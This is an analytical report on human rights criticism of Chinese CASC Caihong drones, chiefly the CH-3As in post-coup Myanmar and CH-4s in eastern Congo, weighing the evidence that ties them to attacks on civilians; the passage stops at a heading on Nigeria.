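# Human rights criticism of the use of CASC's Caihong drones in Myanmar and other conflicts

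## The Caihong drones and how Myanmar came to have them

Caihong ("Rainbow", abbreviated CH) is a family of reconnaissance and attack drones built by the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), a Chinese state-owned company. Armed forces in Asia, Africa and the Middle East fly them, and human rights groups accuse several of those forces of attacking civilians. Myanmar's military, which seized power on 1 February 2021, received about a dozen CH-3As in the mid-2010s, and campaigners want CASC to stop supplying it. Their case depends on which model flew, who sent it and what it did, and these facts are often hard to establish. A "Chinese drone" in a news report may be a CH-3A, an aircraft from another Chinese manufacturer, or a farm drone carrying a mortar round.

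### The maker, the seller and the aircraft

CASC is mainly a space company but also makes missiles and drones. It sells arms abroad through a company it controls, Aerospace Long-March International Trade Co (ALIT), according to *China Aerospace Science and Technology Corp* by the advocacy group Burma Campaign UK. Import logs cited in *Pakistan receives five CH-4 UAVs from China*, by the defence publisher Janes, show that ALIT delivered those aircraft.

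Caihong drones are easy to confuse with the Wing Loong series, which are also propeller-driven Chinese drones armed with small guided missiles. Wing Loongs are made by Chengdu, part of the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned group separate from CASC. Saudi Arabia, for one, has bought both. A Wing Loong strike may be useful evidence about Chinese arms exports, but not about CASC.

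The earliest Caihong models were small reconnaissance aircraft. Two later ones, both able to carry weapons, matter for Myanmar:

| | CH-3A | CH-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wingspan | 8 m | 18 m |
| Maximum take-off weight | 650 kg | 1,300 kg |
| Payload | 180 kg | 345 kg |
| Endurance | 6 or 12 hours, depending on the source | up to 40 hours |
| Control range without a satellite link | 200 km | about 150 km |

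The CH-3A figures, apart from the six hours, are company claims that Wong (2021) reported for Janes. The CH-4 figures come from a less reliable source, an encyclopedia entry copied on the website EncycloSearch. A clear photograph is enough to tell the two drones apart. The CH-3A has small forewings near the nose, swept main wings and a propeller at the back, while the CH-4 looks much like the American Reaper.

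### How a CH-3A works

A crew on the ground flies the CH-3A. Wong describes a typical package as two or three aircraft, a truck with the control station and a support truck. An air force can therefore move the whole set to and from a provincial airstrip. The crew steers the aircraft by radio from the control truck and watches pictures from a turret under its belly. The turret holds a daylight camera and a thermal sensor for use in the dark. It may also contain a laser designator, which points a laser at a target so that a laser-guided missile can steer towards the reflection.

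UAS Vision's 2016 trade-press item *Myanmar Deploys Chinese UAVs in Counter-Insurgency* lists two weapons, the AR-1 laser-guided missile and the YC-200 guided bomb. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, relayed the manufacturer's statement that a CH-3 can fire from 10 km away. People on the ground may never see an aircraft at that distance, so witnesses are a poor source on which model it was.

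The 200 km figure is the maximum claimed line-of-sight control range, meaning the radio signal needs a clear path from truck to aircraft. It is plausible, because at 3,000 metres, the bottom of the CH-3A's preferred altitude band, the curve of the Earth would cut the link at roughly 225 km over flat ground. Hills would shorten the range. After residents of Mandalay photographed a CH-3A in 2021, Wong used this limit to search satellite images of air bases within 200 km of the city and found two of the drones at Shante Air Base, about 122 km away. A satellite link would let the crew control the aircraft from much farther away. EncycloSearch's entry lists one for the CH-3A, but it is unknown whether Myanmar's aircraft have it.

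Wong puts the CH-3A's endurance at up to 12 hours "depending on its configuration", while UAS Vision puts it at six. Weight probably explains most of the gap, since EncycloSearch's entry specifies six hours *with maximum payload*. A CH-3A carrying only its cameras could then fly for up to 12 hours.

### Watching, guiding and striking

A drone like this can contribute to harm without firing anything. Its crew can watch people on a march, see where they go afterwards, and tell soldiers or police. The crew can also guide other weapons by passing coordinates to artillery, jets or snipers, or by holding a laser on a target while another aircraft fires. The drone can also strike with its own missiles or bombs.

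A drone strike leaves fragments that an investigator may be able to match to a Chinese missile, but a drone used to guide other weapons leaves almost no evidence, because the bullet or shell comes from somewhere else. Lintner and Crispin, writing in Asia Times after the coup, reported drones over protests in Mandalay where army snipers had killed demonstrators, and observers suggested that the snipers had probably used the drones' pictures. This is plausible, but it is inferred from the drones and the shootings being in the same place. Proving it would require the radio traffic or a soldier's testimony.

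Whatever the CH-3As are used for, people in Myanmar's armed forces make the decisions. The air force operates the aircraft, and a crew member on the ground releases the weapon. Burma Campaign UK repeats the nickname "killer drones", meaning that the aircraft can carry arms. The complaint against CASC is that it supplies them. Neither Burma Campaign UK nor Wong alleges that a CH-3A selects targets by itself, or that CASC's staff fly it. Nor does *Tatmadaw Deploys Chinese-Made UAVs* ("Tatmadaw" is a name for Myanmar's military), a 2021 satellite-imagery study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.

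### Twelve aircraft and one photograph

Myanmar is usually said to have bought 12 CH-3As. The figure comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), whose arms-transfer data, as reported by CSIS, date the deal to 2014 and 2015. Wong gives a range of 10 to 12 aircraft, delivered around 2013 to 2015. *Wings Along the BRI* (Alden, Krol and colleagues, 2020) also gives 12. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because later authors tend to cite SIPRI, but no competing figure is in circulation.

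Burma Campaign UK's estimate of the price, $48 million, is less certain. It is based on a dozen drones at about $4 million each. UAS Vision's *China to Open a Drone Factory in Saudi Arabia*, from 2017, gives the same unit price for the CH-4, which weighs twice as much as the CH-3A, so Myanmar may well have paid less.

For years, the only public evidence that the drones were in Myanmar was a single photograph. It appeared on Facebook in mid-2016, probably from a serviceman's phone, and showed soldiers preparing a CH-3A for take-off. Bangkok Post's *China weighs up its role in Myanmar peace talks* placed it at an airfield in the north. UAS Vision, drawing on Jane's and The Diplomat, narrowed the location to Lashio in Shan State or Bhamo in Kachin State. Five years later, Wong thought the thick vegetation beside the runway could mean a small airfield in either the north or the south-east.

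The photograph is good evidence that Myanmar had an aircraft able to carry weapons and was flying it away from its main bases. The identification of the model is secure, since few aircraft have that shape. The Bangkok Post also took the picture as proof that the military was "now using armed drones", but the evidence for that is weaker. Wong's description covers the sensor turret, the propeller, the undercarriage and the serial number "04" on the fin, and mentions no missile or bomb.

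There is better evidence that the military used the drones for surveillance before the coup than for attacks. CSIS cites reports that it sent CH-3As to the northern border areas from 2015 or 2016, against the ethnic armed groups that have fought the state for decades. In January 2021 Colonel Win Zaw Oo of the army's Western Command confirmed that it used drones for surveillance in northern Rakhine State, apparently without naming a model. Wong describes the CH-3As as mainly surveillance aircraft, but notes reports that some had struck rebel infrastructure "on several occasions".

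Those reports offer little evidence. Army Recognition, a defence news site, wrote that the army began using combat drones on 2 January 2020 in attacks on Buthidaung and Rathedaung, two townships in Rakhine. It ran a picture of a CH-3 with the story but presented no wreckage, munitions or images from the attacks. The Indian outlet Northeast Now quoted Colonel Khun Okkar, who leads another ethnic armed organisation, as saying the military was trying out surveillance and attack drones against the Arakan Army, the main armed group in Rakhine. Khun Okkar was repeating what others had told him, and the army denied it. Northeast Now also cited Jane's confirmation that CH-3As were flying in the north, which seems to be based on the 2016 photograph. Strikes by CH-3As before 2021 are therefore possible, perhaps likely given what the aircraft was built for, but nobody has publicly linked one to a particular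 attack.

### The factory that may not exist

CSIS's study also claims that CASC "operates a factory in Myanmar that builds newer CH-4s". It gave no source for this and added that it was unclear whether Myanmar had bought any CH-4s. If the factory existed, CASC's involvement would extend beyond the dozen aircraft it delivered some years before the coup to manufacturing drones in Myanmar.

The claim appeared before the study, in a report published in August 2019 by the United Nations Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar. *The economic interests of the Myanmar military* listed CASC among the military's arms suppliers and attributed to it a factory in Myanmar that "builds and sells the CH-4 drone". The only source cited for this was a newspaper article of 26 March 2017. In a footnote to the annex, the Mission warned that its supplier lists were not meant to be exhaustive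 or authoritative.

That article, the South China Morning Post's *Chinese drone factory in Saudi Arabia first in Middle East*, is about an agreement to build CH-4s in Saudi Arabia and mentions Myanmar only in passing. Zhou Chenming, who had once worked for CASC's drone-development subsidiary, said the Saudi plant would be only the third outside China, "following ones in Pakistan and Myanmar". The remark did not include the Myanmar plant's location, opening date or local partner. UAS Vision and a Greek blog, fotavgeia (2017), reprinted it.

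The *List of companies* from the Special Advisory Council for Myanmar, a group of international experts, seems to provide separate confirmation, putting the CH-4 under licensed production. It cites a Defense News item dated 28 March 2017, two days after the Hong Kong paper's article. UAS Vision drew on both outlets for its piece about the Saudi deal, and EncycloSearch's entry cites the UN list. All the claims that can be traced go back to the same week of March 2017, and Zhou is the only named source.

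There are reasons to doubt what Zhou said. The Saudi project is documented. ALIT signed a protocol with a named Saudi company at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi, and CASC signed a partnership with the kingdom's science agency on 16 March. No comparable record has surfaced for Myanmar. Zhou's remark about Pakistan also looks odd, because when Pakistan imported five CH-4s in January 2021, Janes thought they might be for testing, although a local factory had supposedly been making the aircraft for four years. *Burma's Quest for Drone Supremacy*, written by University of Texas researchers and published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, found no photograph or video to support reports that Myanmar's military was flying CH-4s, and described the military's own attempts at drone production as mostly a failure. Arnold (2026), in *How Myanmar’s War Became the World’s Second Biggest Drone Fight*, relayed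 reports that unnamed Chinese companies had entered talks with the military about producing drones under licence. Such talks would be less newsworthy if CASC had been running a plant in Myanmar since 2017.

None of this rules out a factory. Zhou had worked in the business and may have known of a workshop, or of an agreement that came to nothing. But the claim should not be used in arguments about CASC's responsibility until there is evidence of a site, a contract or an aircraft.

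The Special Advisory Council also lists the Yellow Cat A2, a drone made in Myanmar, as a local variant of the CH-3A, but this claim has a similar weakness. The council cites a 2016 article in The Diplomat. UAS Vision's summary, which draws on The Diplomat, mentions Chinese Sky-02A drones and then Yellow Cats, "which are domestic versions of the Chinese UAV". "The Chinese UAV" could refer to the Sky-02A or the CH-3A. The Texas researchers noticed that people had described the Yellow Cat as a copy of both, and they published pictures of a very simple early version from 2007, years before the first CH-3A arrived.

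### The coup and the air war

On 1 February 2021 the military overthrew the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi, alleging fraud in an election that international monitors had judged fair. Mass protests followed. Security forces killed more than 500 people in the first months, and many opponents of the coup took up arms, often alongside the older ethnic armed groups. Only the military had jets and helicopters, and it used them against villages, schools and hospitals as well as fighters. Arnold cites nearly 500 air strikes on civilian communities by 2025, with more than 4,000 civilians dead. ACLED, a project that records violent events from published reports, put deaths from all the fighting at 80,000 or more by mid-2025. The resistance was the first to use drones in large numbers, mostly Chinese agricultural multicopters that dropped improvised bombs. The military started the war with its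 few CH-3As, which Arnold describes as surveillance aircraft, and adopted the resistance's approach only in 2024, when it bought 2,000 to 3,000 agricultural drones from China and refitted them. Arnold also cites an estimate that drones carry out a third of aerial attacks on civilians, but gives no breakdown by model. CASC's aircraft probably account for a small part of those drone attacks, since the country has about a dozen CH-3As and thousands of multicopters.

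## What has been documented in Myanmar since the 2021 coup

The evidence that Myanmar has used its CH-3As for surveillance since the coup is much stronger than the evidence that it has used them for strikes. Researchers have counted dozens of drone attacks on civilians, but they relied on news reports, which seldom include the drone's model.

### A CH-3A over Mandalay

In March 2021, pictures of drones over Mandalay circulated on social media. The drones flew low enough for residents to see and hear them. Wong counted at least two types. One, which orbited the city in late March, had the CH-3A's distinctive shape.

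Wong then searched satellite images and found the two CH-3As at Shante Air Base, within control range of Mandalay. Nobody had documented the type at a main air force base before. The match depends on type and distance, since no serial number links the drone over Mandalay to either aircraft at Shante. The satellite photographed the base on 31 January, the day before the coup and about two months before the drone appeared over the city. Wong could not tell whether Shante was their permanent base or whether the military had moved them there for the coup.

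CSIS found one CH-3A at Shante in a satellite image from 10 February and noted that the base housed a CH-3A unit, but said it was "unclear" whether these aircraft had monitored the protests. That caution was reasonable, because an image of a parked drone shows only what the air force had available. The pictures from Mandalay show that a CH-3A flew over the city, but not where its camera was pointing or who was watching the feed.

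*Myanmar Air Force Seen Using Chinese Drones to Monitor Protests*, by the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia, quotes Janes as saying the drones were "likely" used to watch events in real time and direct security forces. Janes also suggested that the military might be intercepting communications or trying to frighten people, and cited research on how American drones had affected communities in Pakistan. Intimidation would help explain why the drones flew low, since the CH-3A works best at 3,000 to 5,000 metres, where few people in the street would notice it.

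It is hard to think of an innocent reason for orbiting a camera aircraft over a city in revolt, so surveillance is probable.

Linking it to particular killings is harder. ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) states as fact that the military used drones "extensively for surveillance" during its first killings of protesters, but its footnote leads back to the Asia Times article that relayed the suggestion about army snipers.

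Some of the drones over Mandalay were of other types. One crashed there in May 2021, and people who saw the photographs disagreed on whether it was a Chinese Sky-02 or a Myanmar-made Yellow Cat. The University of Texas team writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative noticed that the undercarriage and tail did not match the Sky-02, and thought it was more likely a local variant.

### Strikes counted from news reports

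Tearline's *Wings of Violence*, published on a US government website for open-source satellite research, comes closer than any other study to connecting CH-3As with attacks on civilians. It starts from ACLED's records for 1 February 2021 to 21 March 2025, which condense local news reports into a short note on each event, with a date and an approximate location. The study kept the air and drone strikes in Mandalay, Sagaing and Magway, three regions of central Myanmar with some of the heaviest fighting, and dropped events whose location was too vague. It then used the notes to establish what kind of aircraft had attacked.

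| Aircraft named in the report | Strikes | Civilian targeting | Average distance from assigned base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet | 242 | 98 | 148 km |
| Mi-35 helicopter | 159 | 33 | 94 km |
| Drone | 116 | 69 | 212 km |

Another 592 strikes were by "aircraft" of an unspecified type. ACLED uses "civilian targeting" for events in which civilians were the main or only target, so the category excludes people who died in attacks on other targets.

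On these figures, 59% of the drone strikes targeted civilians, against 40% of the jet strikes. I would not rely on the comparison, because the study's totals conflict. It gives 1,154 strikes in one place and 1,354 in another, and either 385 or 467 cases of civilian targeting, so the 69 and the 116 may come from different versions of the data. ACLED's counting rules also affect the proportion. When a drone drops a bomb during active fighting, ACLED records only a battle, which leaves many attacks on fighters out of the strike count. It also counts several strikes on one place in one day as a single event.

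Tearline attributes a third of the civilian-targeting strikes to drones, counting only those where the report identified the aircraft. The 69 drone strikes are about 15% of all 467. Arnold's estimate that drones carry out a third of aerial attacks on civilians may have the same source, in which case it also covers only strikes where the aircraft was identified.

The study also checked satellite images for damage, using a random sample of 50 of the 187 strikes that had reportedly hit schools, medical buildings or religious sites. Only 22 had usable images from before and after, and nine of those showed damage. Many small bombs leave no hole visible from space, so this is useful support for the local reporting, but the images don't show what dropped the bombs.

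### Why the drones seem to fly 212 km

The average distance for drones, 212 km, is odd because the CH-3A's claimed radio link reaches only 200 km. The aircraft itself could easily fly that far, since it cruises at around 200 km/h and UAS Vision gives its total range as 960 km. The median distance in the study is 217 km, so at least half of the drone strikes were beyond the reach of a control truck at Shante. A multicopter could not have made the journey, since small attack models on ACLED's list of the military's drones stay in the air for between 16 and 50 minutes.

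With satellite control, a CH-3A would not need a direct radio link to its operators. The International Institute for Strategic Studies in London (IISS, 2026) says small drones have traditionally depended on such a link, and only larger ones have carried satellite equipment. Russia and Ukraine have also used one drone to relay signals to another. Nobody has published evidence that Myanmar's CH-3As can be controlled by satellite or through a relay drone.

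The military could also have moved the control truck. Before the coup it presumably flew CH-3As from Bhamo or Lashio, far north of Shante, as iHLS's *Chinese UAVs See Action In Myanmar* reported. Tearline's coordinates put the helicopter base at Monywa about 165 km north-west of Shante. A control truck there would bring much of southern Sagaing within range. This is quite feasible, but again no such truck has been sighted.

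A simpler explanation for the 212 km figure is how the study assigned bases. Tearline drew lines to the strike locations from the closest plausible base, without observing the drones take off, and Shante was the only base known to host CH-3s. The figure is therefore best read as the average distance between Shante and the places that drones hit, regardless of the type of drone or where it was launched. If soldiers launched a multicopter from a hilltop 5 km from a village, the study could record it as a flight of more than 200 km. Jets and helicopters had several possible bases, which helps to explain their shorter distances.

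For the same reason, the study's finding that Shante was the main base for drone strikes is mostly an assumption. The study assumed that the military was known to use only CH-3s and CH-4s for drone strikes before January 2025, citing RFA's *Myanmar military adds advanced Chinese drones to arsenal*, from May 2024. Yet that article quotes a former air force captain, Ze Thu Aung, as saying the military mostly used the same kinds of drone as the rebels. So the military was already flying multicopters during the last year of the study, when more than half of all the air and drone strikes recorded across Myanmar took place. Some of the 116 strikes may well have been by CH-3As, but the data don't show how many.

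### Reports of CH-4s and better night vision

The same RFA article is the main source for the claim that Myanmar's military flies CH-4s, but its accounts do not all describe the same aircraft. An official from a resistance drone team said the military's new "CH-2 and CH-4" drones included six-bladed hexacopters that took off vertically. The CH-4 has fixed wings, so the official was describing a different aircraft or had the name wrong. RFA also cited a 25 April 2024 report by People's Media, a pro-military outlet, that CH-4s had joined an offensive in Kayin State. The outlet might have known, but it also had a reason to make the offensive sound formidable.

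Ze Thu Aung's account is more plausible. The captain described a large missile-carrying drone that needed a runway, which fits the CH-4, and said the military had "largely refrained" from using it, which implies that it owned some. But RFA gave no delivery date, base or serial number to check, and the Texas researchers found no pictures. Tearline found no CH-4 in satellite images of air bases in or next to its three regions up to March 2025, although elsewhere it treats the CH-4 as one of the military's known strike drones. ACLED's list includes the CH-4 under "licensed production", but the list is compiled from media reports and interviews, and the wording matches the Special Advisory Council's. Myanmar may have a few CH-4s, but I know of no good evidence that the military has attacked anyone there with one.

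Tearline's account of infrared cameras contains a similar confusion. It says the air force was looking to upgrade its CH-3s with them in early 2025 to make night operations easier, but its source, Janes' *Myanmar military adapts FLIR systems for expanding drone war* (2025), describes a different aircraft. (FLIR, or forward-looking infrared, is a type of thermal camera.) Janes studied propaganda footage of fighting around the prison in Bhamo, Kachin State, on the night of 6 February. The thermal footage showed soldiers running between buildings, then bombs falling on them from the same rotary drone that was filming. The article does not mention the CH-3, and the CH-3A probably did not need this upgrade because it already had a thermal sensor. The new development at Bhamo was that much cheaper drones could find people in the dark.

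### What the military mostly flies

Investigators who have examined the military's drones have found multicopters. In late 2024 a field team from Conflict Armament Research, a group that traces weapons, examined parts of downed drones in Kayah State, in eastern Myanmar. The group's report, *European components used to harden Myanmar weaponised drones*, describes four- and six-rotor aircraft with release mechanisms under their frames that could drop mortar rounds and locally made bombs. Two navigation modules recovered from the drones contained European technology that resists jamming. The team traced these parts to a company on the Chinese border, which had diverted them within weeks of receiving them despite signing a promise that they would not be used militarily.

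Wreckage is the best kind of attribution evidence because anyone can check a serial number or a part against a supplier's records. But it underrepresents CH-3As, even if they fly often, because a CH-3A at 3,000 metres is out of reach of most resistance weapons, while multicopters fly low and often crash or get shot down.

Other evidence also suggests that small drones predominate. Reuters interviewed a fighter whose unit had shot down a military drone, identified it as Chinese from its components and found that it had been modified for combat. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar military regime allegedly deploys Chinese-made drones in conflict zones* relays The Irrawaddy's March 2025 finding that most of the military's drones were Chinese models able to take off vertically, alongside agricultural drones. China denies direct sales. Drone units were attached to almost all important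 hilltop bases and to mobile columns, so they did not need to fly from Shante.

Witnesses who correctly report a fixed-wing drone may have seen a model other than a Caihong. In *Myanmar's drone warfare directorate rolls out new UCAV*, Davis describes a delta-winged drone, made in Myanmar, that dives into its target and explodes. It first appeared in footage from Rakhine in December 2024 and reached Kayin State the following month. The military also flies Russian fixed-wing drones for reconnaissance.

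By ACLED's count, the military had carried out more than 570 drone strikes by May 2025, killing at least 191 people, at least 158 of them civilians. The civilian share is high, but ACLED's rule about battles raises it by keeping many dead fighters out of the total. ACLED does not divide the deaths by drone model. It says the military's drone operations advanced little until 2024, and RFA's casualty figures are consistent with this. RFA recorded four civilians injured by military drones in the last four months of 2023, then five killed and 26 injured in the first four months of 2024. The change was the addition of multicopters to the CH-3As, which the military had by then owned for about a decade.

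Low-flying crewed aircraft have since become another major danger. Fortify Rights (2026), a human rights group, collected data on 304 attacks on civilians by paramotors (paragliders with engines) and gyrocopters (very light aircraft with free-spinning rotors) between December 2024 and 11 January 2026. The group interviewed 15 people, including survivors and former air force personnel, and combined their accounts with open sources and data from the National Unity Government, the parallel government formed by opponents of the coup.

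The worst attack it described took place on 6 October 2025 in Bon To village, Sagaing. About a hundred people had gathered in a school compound for a candlelit festival and a protest against the coming elections. A paramotor dropped two bombs, killing at least 24 people and injuring 61. An organiser heard no engine and said the crews had switched off their motors to glide in. A survivor of such a night attack could easily have called it a drone strike. According to Janes, the military's Drone Force Directorate also runs the paramotor programme, whose first recorded sorties flew from Shante, so even a confirmed flight from there would be weak evidence of a CH-3A.

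### No known attack tied to a CH-3A

No public report appears to link a specific attack on civilians in Myanmar since the coup to a CH-3A by identifying its airframe, wreckage or munitions. Many reports describe drone attacks, some with details about the victims, but they usually identify the weapon only as "a drone".

Karen Human Rights Group's *Dooplaya District Incident Report* (2026) records a strike that killed two women, injured a child and destroyed a shop in a village in south-eastern Myanmar at about 10 am on 31 March 2026. Burma News International's *Myanmar Junta Drone Strike Kills Five Civilians, Including Infant, in Karenni State* describes an attack in Hpruso Township in August 2026, in which a drone dropped two heavy bombs on a residential area. The dead included a five-month-old baby. The drone might have been a CH-3A or a large agricultural drone. Bomb fragments or crater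 measurements might help identify it.

In other cases, the reported details suggest that the aircraft was not a CH-3A. A first-person-view drone, a small aircraft whose pilot steers through its onboard camera, killed a displaced 63-year-old woman in Rakhine, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar Junta Drone Attack Kills Displaced Elderly Woman in Rakhine State*. Opposition authorities said an attack on a village school in November 2026 killed at least 30 people and involved four 500-pound bombs, 12 shells and seven suicide drones, according to CNA's *Myanmar military airstrike on village school kills at least 30 people* (2026). The CH-3A is not a suicide drone, and its maximum payload is 180 kg, less than the weight of one 500-pound bomb (about 227 kg).

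A CH-3A could still have scouted such a target, though that role would be the hardest to prove. For example, Chinland Guardian's *SSPC airstrike killed five civilians in Mi-Ae village, Magway Region* (2026) cites a local source who reported a military drone about an hour before a jet bombed the village on 5 February 2026. The source did not identify the drone but connected it with the nearby town of Kyaukhtu, which suggests a small local model.

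The lack of a confirmed CH-3A strike is weak evidence that none has happened. Investigators would look for fragments of the drone's AR-1 missiles. But Tearline cites a defector from Mingaladon Air Base who estimated that 95 to 98% of the air force's bombs are made in Myanmar. If a CH-3A dropped one of those, the fragments would show that the bomb was made locally but not which aircraft dropped it.

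## Civilian harm linked to Caihong drones in other conflicts

In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, UN investigators have established how many CH-4s the army had, where it kept them and who flew them. Nobody has published that much about Myanmar's CH-3As. Drone strikes in eastern Congo have killed civilians, but the published accounts of those deaths do not identify the drones, and the army also has Turkish models. The evidence from Nigeria, Sudan and Yemen likewise does not identify the drones that killed civilians.

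### Congo's five CH-4s

Congo's army is fighting M23, a Rwandan-backed rebel group that captured Goma and Bukavu, the main cities of the east, in early 2025. The army is weaker on the ground and depends heavily on aircraft. AFP's *Drones enter fray of DR Congo's eastern conflict* (2026) reports that the army has bought two models of long-range attack drone, the Chinese CH-4 and the Turkish Anka.

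The most detailed account of Congo's CH-4s is the *Midterm report of the Group of Experts* (2025), by the UN panel that monitors sanctions on the country for the Security Council. According to the report, the army had five, two at Kisangani and three in Kinshasa. Until July 2025 a private military company called Congo Aviation, formerly Agemira, operated them, along with four Sukhoi Su-25 attack jets and 11 helicopters. The company then lost its contract amid accusations that it was partly to blame for the fall of Goma and Bukavu. The government hired the company's CH-4 pilots, "identified as Algerian nationals", directly. The experts attribute this to unnamed sources in the army, private military companies, the UN, intelligence services and civil society, though their rules require corroboration.

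If one of Congo's CH-4s kills civilians, a foreign contractor may have released the weapon. Behalal (2026), in *Violence for Sale*, argues that Congo's outsourcing of security has blurred the boundary between the state and private interests. But the government now hires the CH-4 pilots directly rather than through a company, which has arguably made responsibility clearer.

The UN Group of Experts also describes Kisangani's airport as a base for drone operations. AFP puts the front about 400 km away. The CH-4's control range is roughly 150 km without a satellite link, so the crews must have such a link, hand the aircraft over to a control station farther east, or launch some flights from elsewhere.

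Jets also fly from Kisangani, so a strike launched from there did not necessarily involve a CH-4. Two attacks on the Twangiza gold mine, which M23 had seized, are also hard to link to a particular aircraft. On 15 October 2025, at about 4 am, the army hit the mine's generators, with no reported civilian casualties. Eight days later, at about 1 am, it destroyed two fuel tanks and part of the processing plant. The UN experts blamed the army based on photographs, satellite images and testimony from workers, but they did not name the aircraft. A drone with a thermal camera would suit night attacks like these, but it could have been an Anka as easily as a CH-4.

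The UN Group of Experts sent its next full report, *5 June 2026 letter from the Group of Experts* (2026), to the Security Council in June. An Associated Press summary in Newsday covers breaches of the December 2025 peace agreement and abuses by all sides, but does not mention drones. The 2025 findings on the CH-4s concern ownership, bases and crews. A case about civilian harm also needs evidence from the places hit.

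### Strikes in the South Kivu highlands

Some of that evidence comes from the highlands around Minembwe, in South Kivu province. M23 and an allied armed group, the Twirwaneho, hold the town, and the army and its allies surround it. Human Rights Watch's *DR Congo* (April 2026) describes credible information about eight incidents involving drone strikes in the province between January and March.

At least two people died in attacks that witnesses and relatives blamed on drones. An 86-year-old man died on 23 March while tending cattle near Minembwe, and a 14-year-old boy died a week later in fields near his home in Fizi territory. Human Rights Watch could not determine whether the attackers were aiming at a military target. Residents said drones had also destroyed houses and killed scores of livestock.

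An apparent drone attack on 9 March damaged a community radio station in Madegu, near Minembwe, in an area that had been without a phone network for more than a year. A witness said people there had learned to run when they saw reconnaissance drones. The journalists ran, and the drones fired on the station and chased them into a neighbouring field. A photograph showed at least four damaged solar panels. Another apparent attack one night that month hit a church in Ilundu village. Human Rights Watch examined nine photographs and a video, which showed two large holes in the roof.

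The organisation could not establish who was responsible, but said the targets suggested that the army or allied fighters controlled the drones. This inference is reasonable because the strikes mostly hit people living in or near territory held by the army's enemies. It still leaves several possible operators, since local militias known as Wazalendo and about 4,000 Burundian troops fight alongside the army. Human Rights Watch asked the army's regional commander about the strikes on 4 April and had received no answer when it published.

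M23's political leader, Corneille Nangaa, made a more definite accusation. According to TimesLIVE's *DRC rebel leader claims responsibility for drone attack on Kisangani* (2026), he said the army had used both Sukhoi jets and combat drones against civilians around Minembwe since 22 January. He had a motive to say so, because he had just claimed responsibility for an attack on the airport those aircraft flew from. Even if the accusation is true, he did not specify which drones were used.

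The physical evidence described so far does not establish which drone model was used either. A missile from a CH-4 or a bomb from a multicopter could make a hole in a church roof. The damage visible in photographs of the radio station was modest enough to have come from a small munition. Human Rights Watch did not report finding any fragments of the weapons.

### The Goma strike and the market at Mushaki

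The most prominent case is a strike on Goma, which M23 has held since January 2025. On 11 March 2026, an explosive device launched from a drone hit a residential compound in the Himbi district where international aid workers lived. It killed a French UNICEF employee and two other people, according to AFP and Insecurity Insight (2026), a group that studies threats to aid workers.

The next day Serwat (2026), ACLED's senior Africa analyst, judged in *Ladd Serwat on the Congolose military's involvement in Goma strikes* that there was a "high likelihood" of army involvement, but said that the type of drone or missile and the launch point were unclear. Serwat pointed to the army's earlier attacks. ACLED had documented more than 60 air and drone strikes by the army since the start of the year, and attributed fewer than 5% of the strikes in 2025 and 2026 to M23, its allies or Rwanda. The army had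 also been targeting M23's leaders, and had killed the group's spokesperson near the Rubaya mines earlier in the year. On 7 March it had struck near Mushaki, west of Goma, while M23 fought Wazalendo militias north of the city.

The argument is reasonable. If one side carries out more than nine in ten strikes, it is the obvious suspect for the next one, especially when the target is in enemy territory. But ACLED's figures combine jets with drones, so they are weak evidence of how often the army uses CH-4s. They also depend on earlier attributions, some of which may have been based on similar reasoning about who controlled the territory.

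The army's opponents also have drones. The UN's *Final report of the Group of Experts* (2025) found that Rwandan forces had used armed drones in eastern Congo, and M23 claimed the attack on Kisangani airport in early February 2026, in which eight drones struck within 24 hours. Lightweight explosive drones probably could not have reached Kisangani from M23's bases. Security sources told AFP that the intelligence services thought a team had crept close to the airport and launched them there. Someone could have done the same outside Goma. The pro-government Wazalendo were fighting just north of the city, so even if the government's side was responsible, the weapon might not have been a large army drone.

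According to Africanews (2026), Vivian van de Perre, deputy head of the UN peacekeeping mission, raised the Goma and Kisangani incidents at the Security Council in March and warned that offensive drones endangered civilians. On 26 June, France's ambassador asked the Council for transparency about who had carried out the Goma strike. In July, Insecurity Insight still described the attacker as an unidentified party to the conflict.

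In May a drone attack wounded at least 25 civilians in Mushaki, which is about 40 km from Goma and also under M23 control. Witnesses said the attack hit a market. Jean-Claude Tusenge, a father of six, was walking there from the fields when the explosion hit him in the stomach and he passed out. A two-year-old girl was also wounded, and doctors had not yet been able to remove all the shrapnel from her body. Africanews reported that the army had Turkish and Chinese attack drones and that M23 also used drones. The United States condemned the attack without saying who carried it out. The shrapnel might help identify the munition, but no analysis of it appears to have been published.

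In early July the army in turn accused M23 of killing about a dozen people with drones in the village of Bidjaga, in South Kivu, according to METIS's *UAV event in Congo* (2026), an entry in an event database that does not verify its sources. Drone deaths in eastern Congo therefore should not all be attributed to the army, let alone to CH-4s. The army could plausibly have used CH-4s in several of the attacks on M23-held territory, but none of the accounts above links one to a civilian death.

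### Fifty strikes in six African countries

Drone Wars UK, a group that campaigns against armed drones, has counted at least 943 civilians killed in 50 drone incidents in Africa between November 2021 and November 2024. The incident list published with its report *Death on Delivery* does not attribute any of the incidents to a Caihong drone.

| Country where the strike took place | Incidents | Incidents with a drone model named |
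|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 26 | 2, both Bayraktar TB2 |
| Mali | 11 | 0 |
| Burkina Faso | 6 | 1, Bayraktar TB2 |
| Sudan | 4 | 0 |
| Nigeria | 1 | 0 |
| Somalia | 1 | 0 |
| Mali, listed under Burkina Faso | 1 | 0 |

The strongest evidence for the use of the TB2, a Turkish drone, comes from Dedebit, in Ethiopia's Tigray region, where a strike on a camp for displaced people killed at least 56 in January 2022. Analysts found shrapnel there from a MAM-L, a Turkish munition that TB2s usually carry. The evidence is weaker for a strike on a nursery school in Mekelle that August. Satellite images from the previous day showed TB2s at an airport in the region. The identification of TB2s in Burkina Faso is based on television footage of strikes in several places.

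The other 47 entries do not include the drone model, so Caihongs may have carried out some of those attacks. But the list is not enough to estimate how many, and the 943 deaths cannot be treated as the death toll from CASC's drones. The total also excludes the strikes around Goma and Minembwe, because Congo is not among the six countries.

### Nigeria's CH-3As and Tudun Biri

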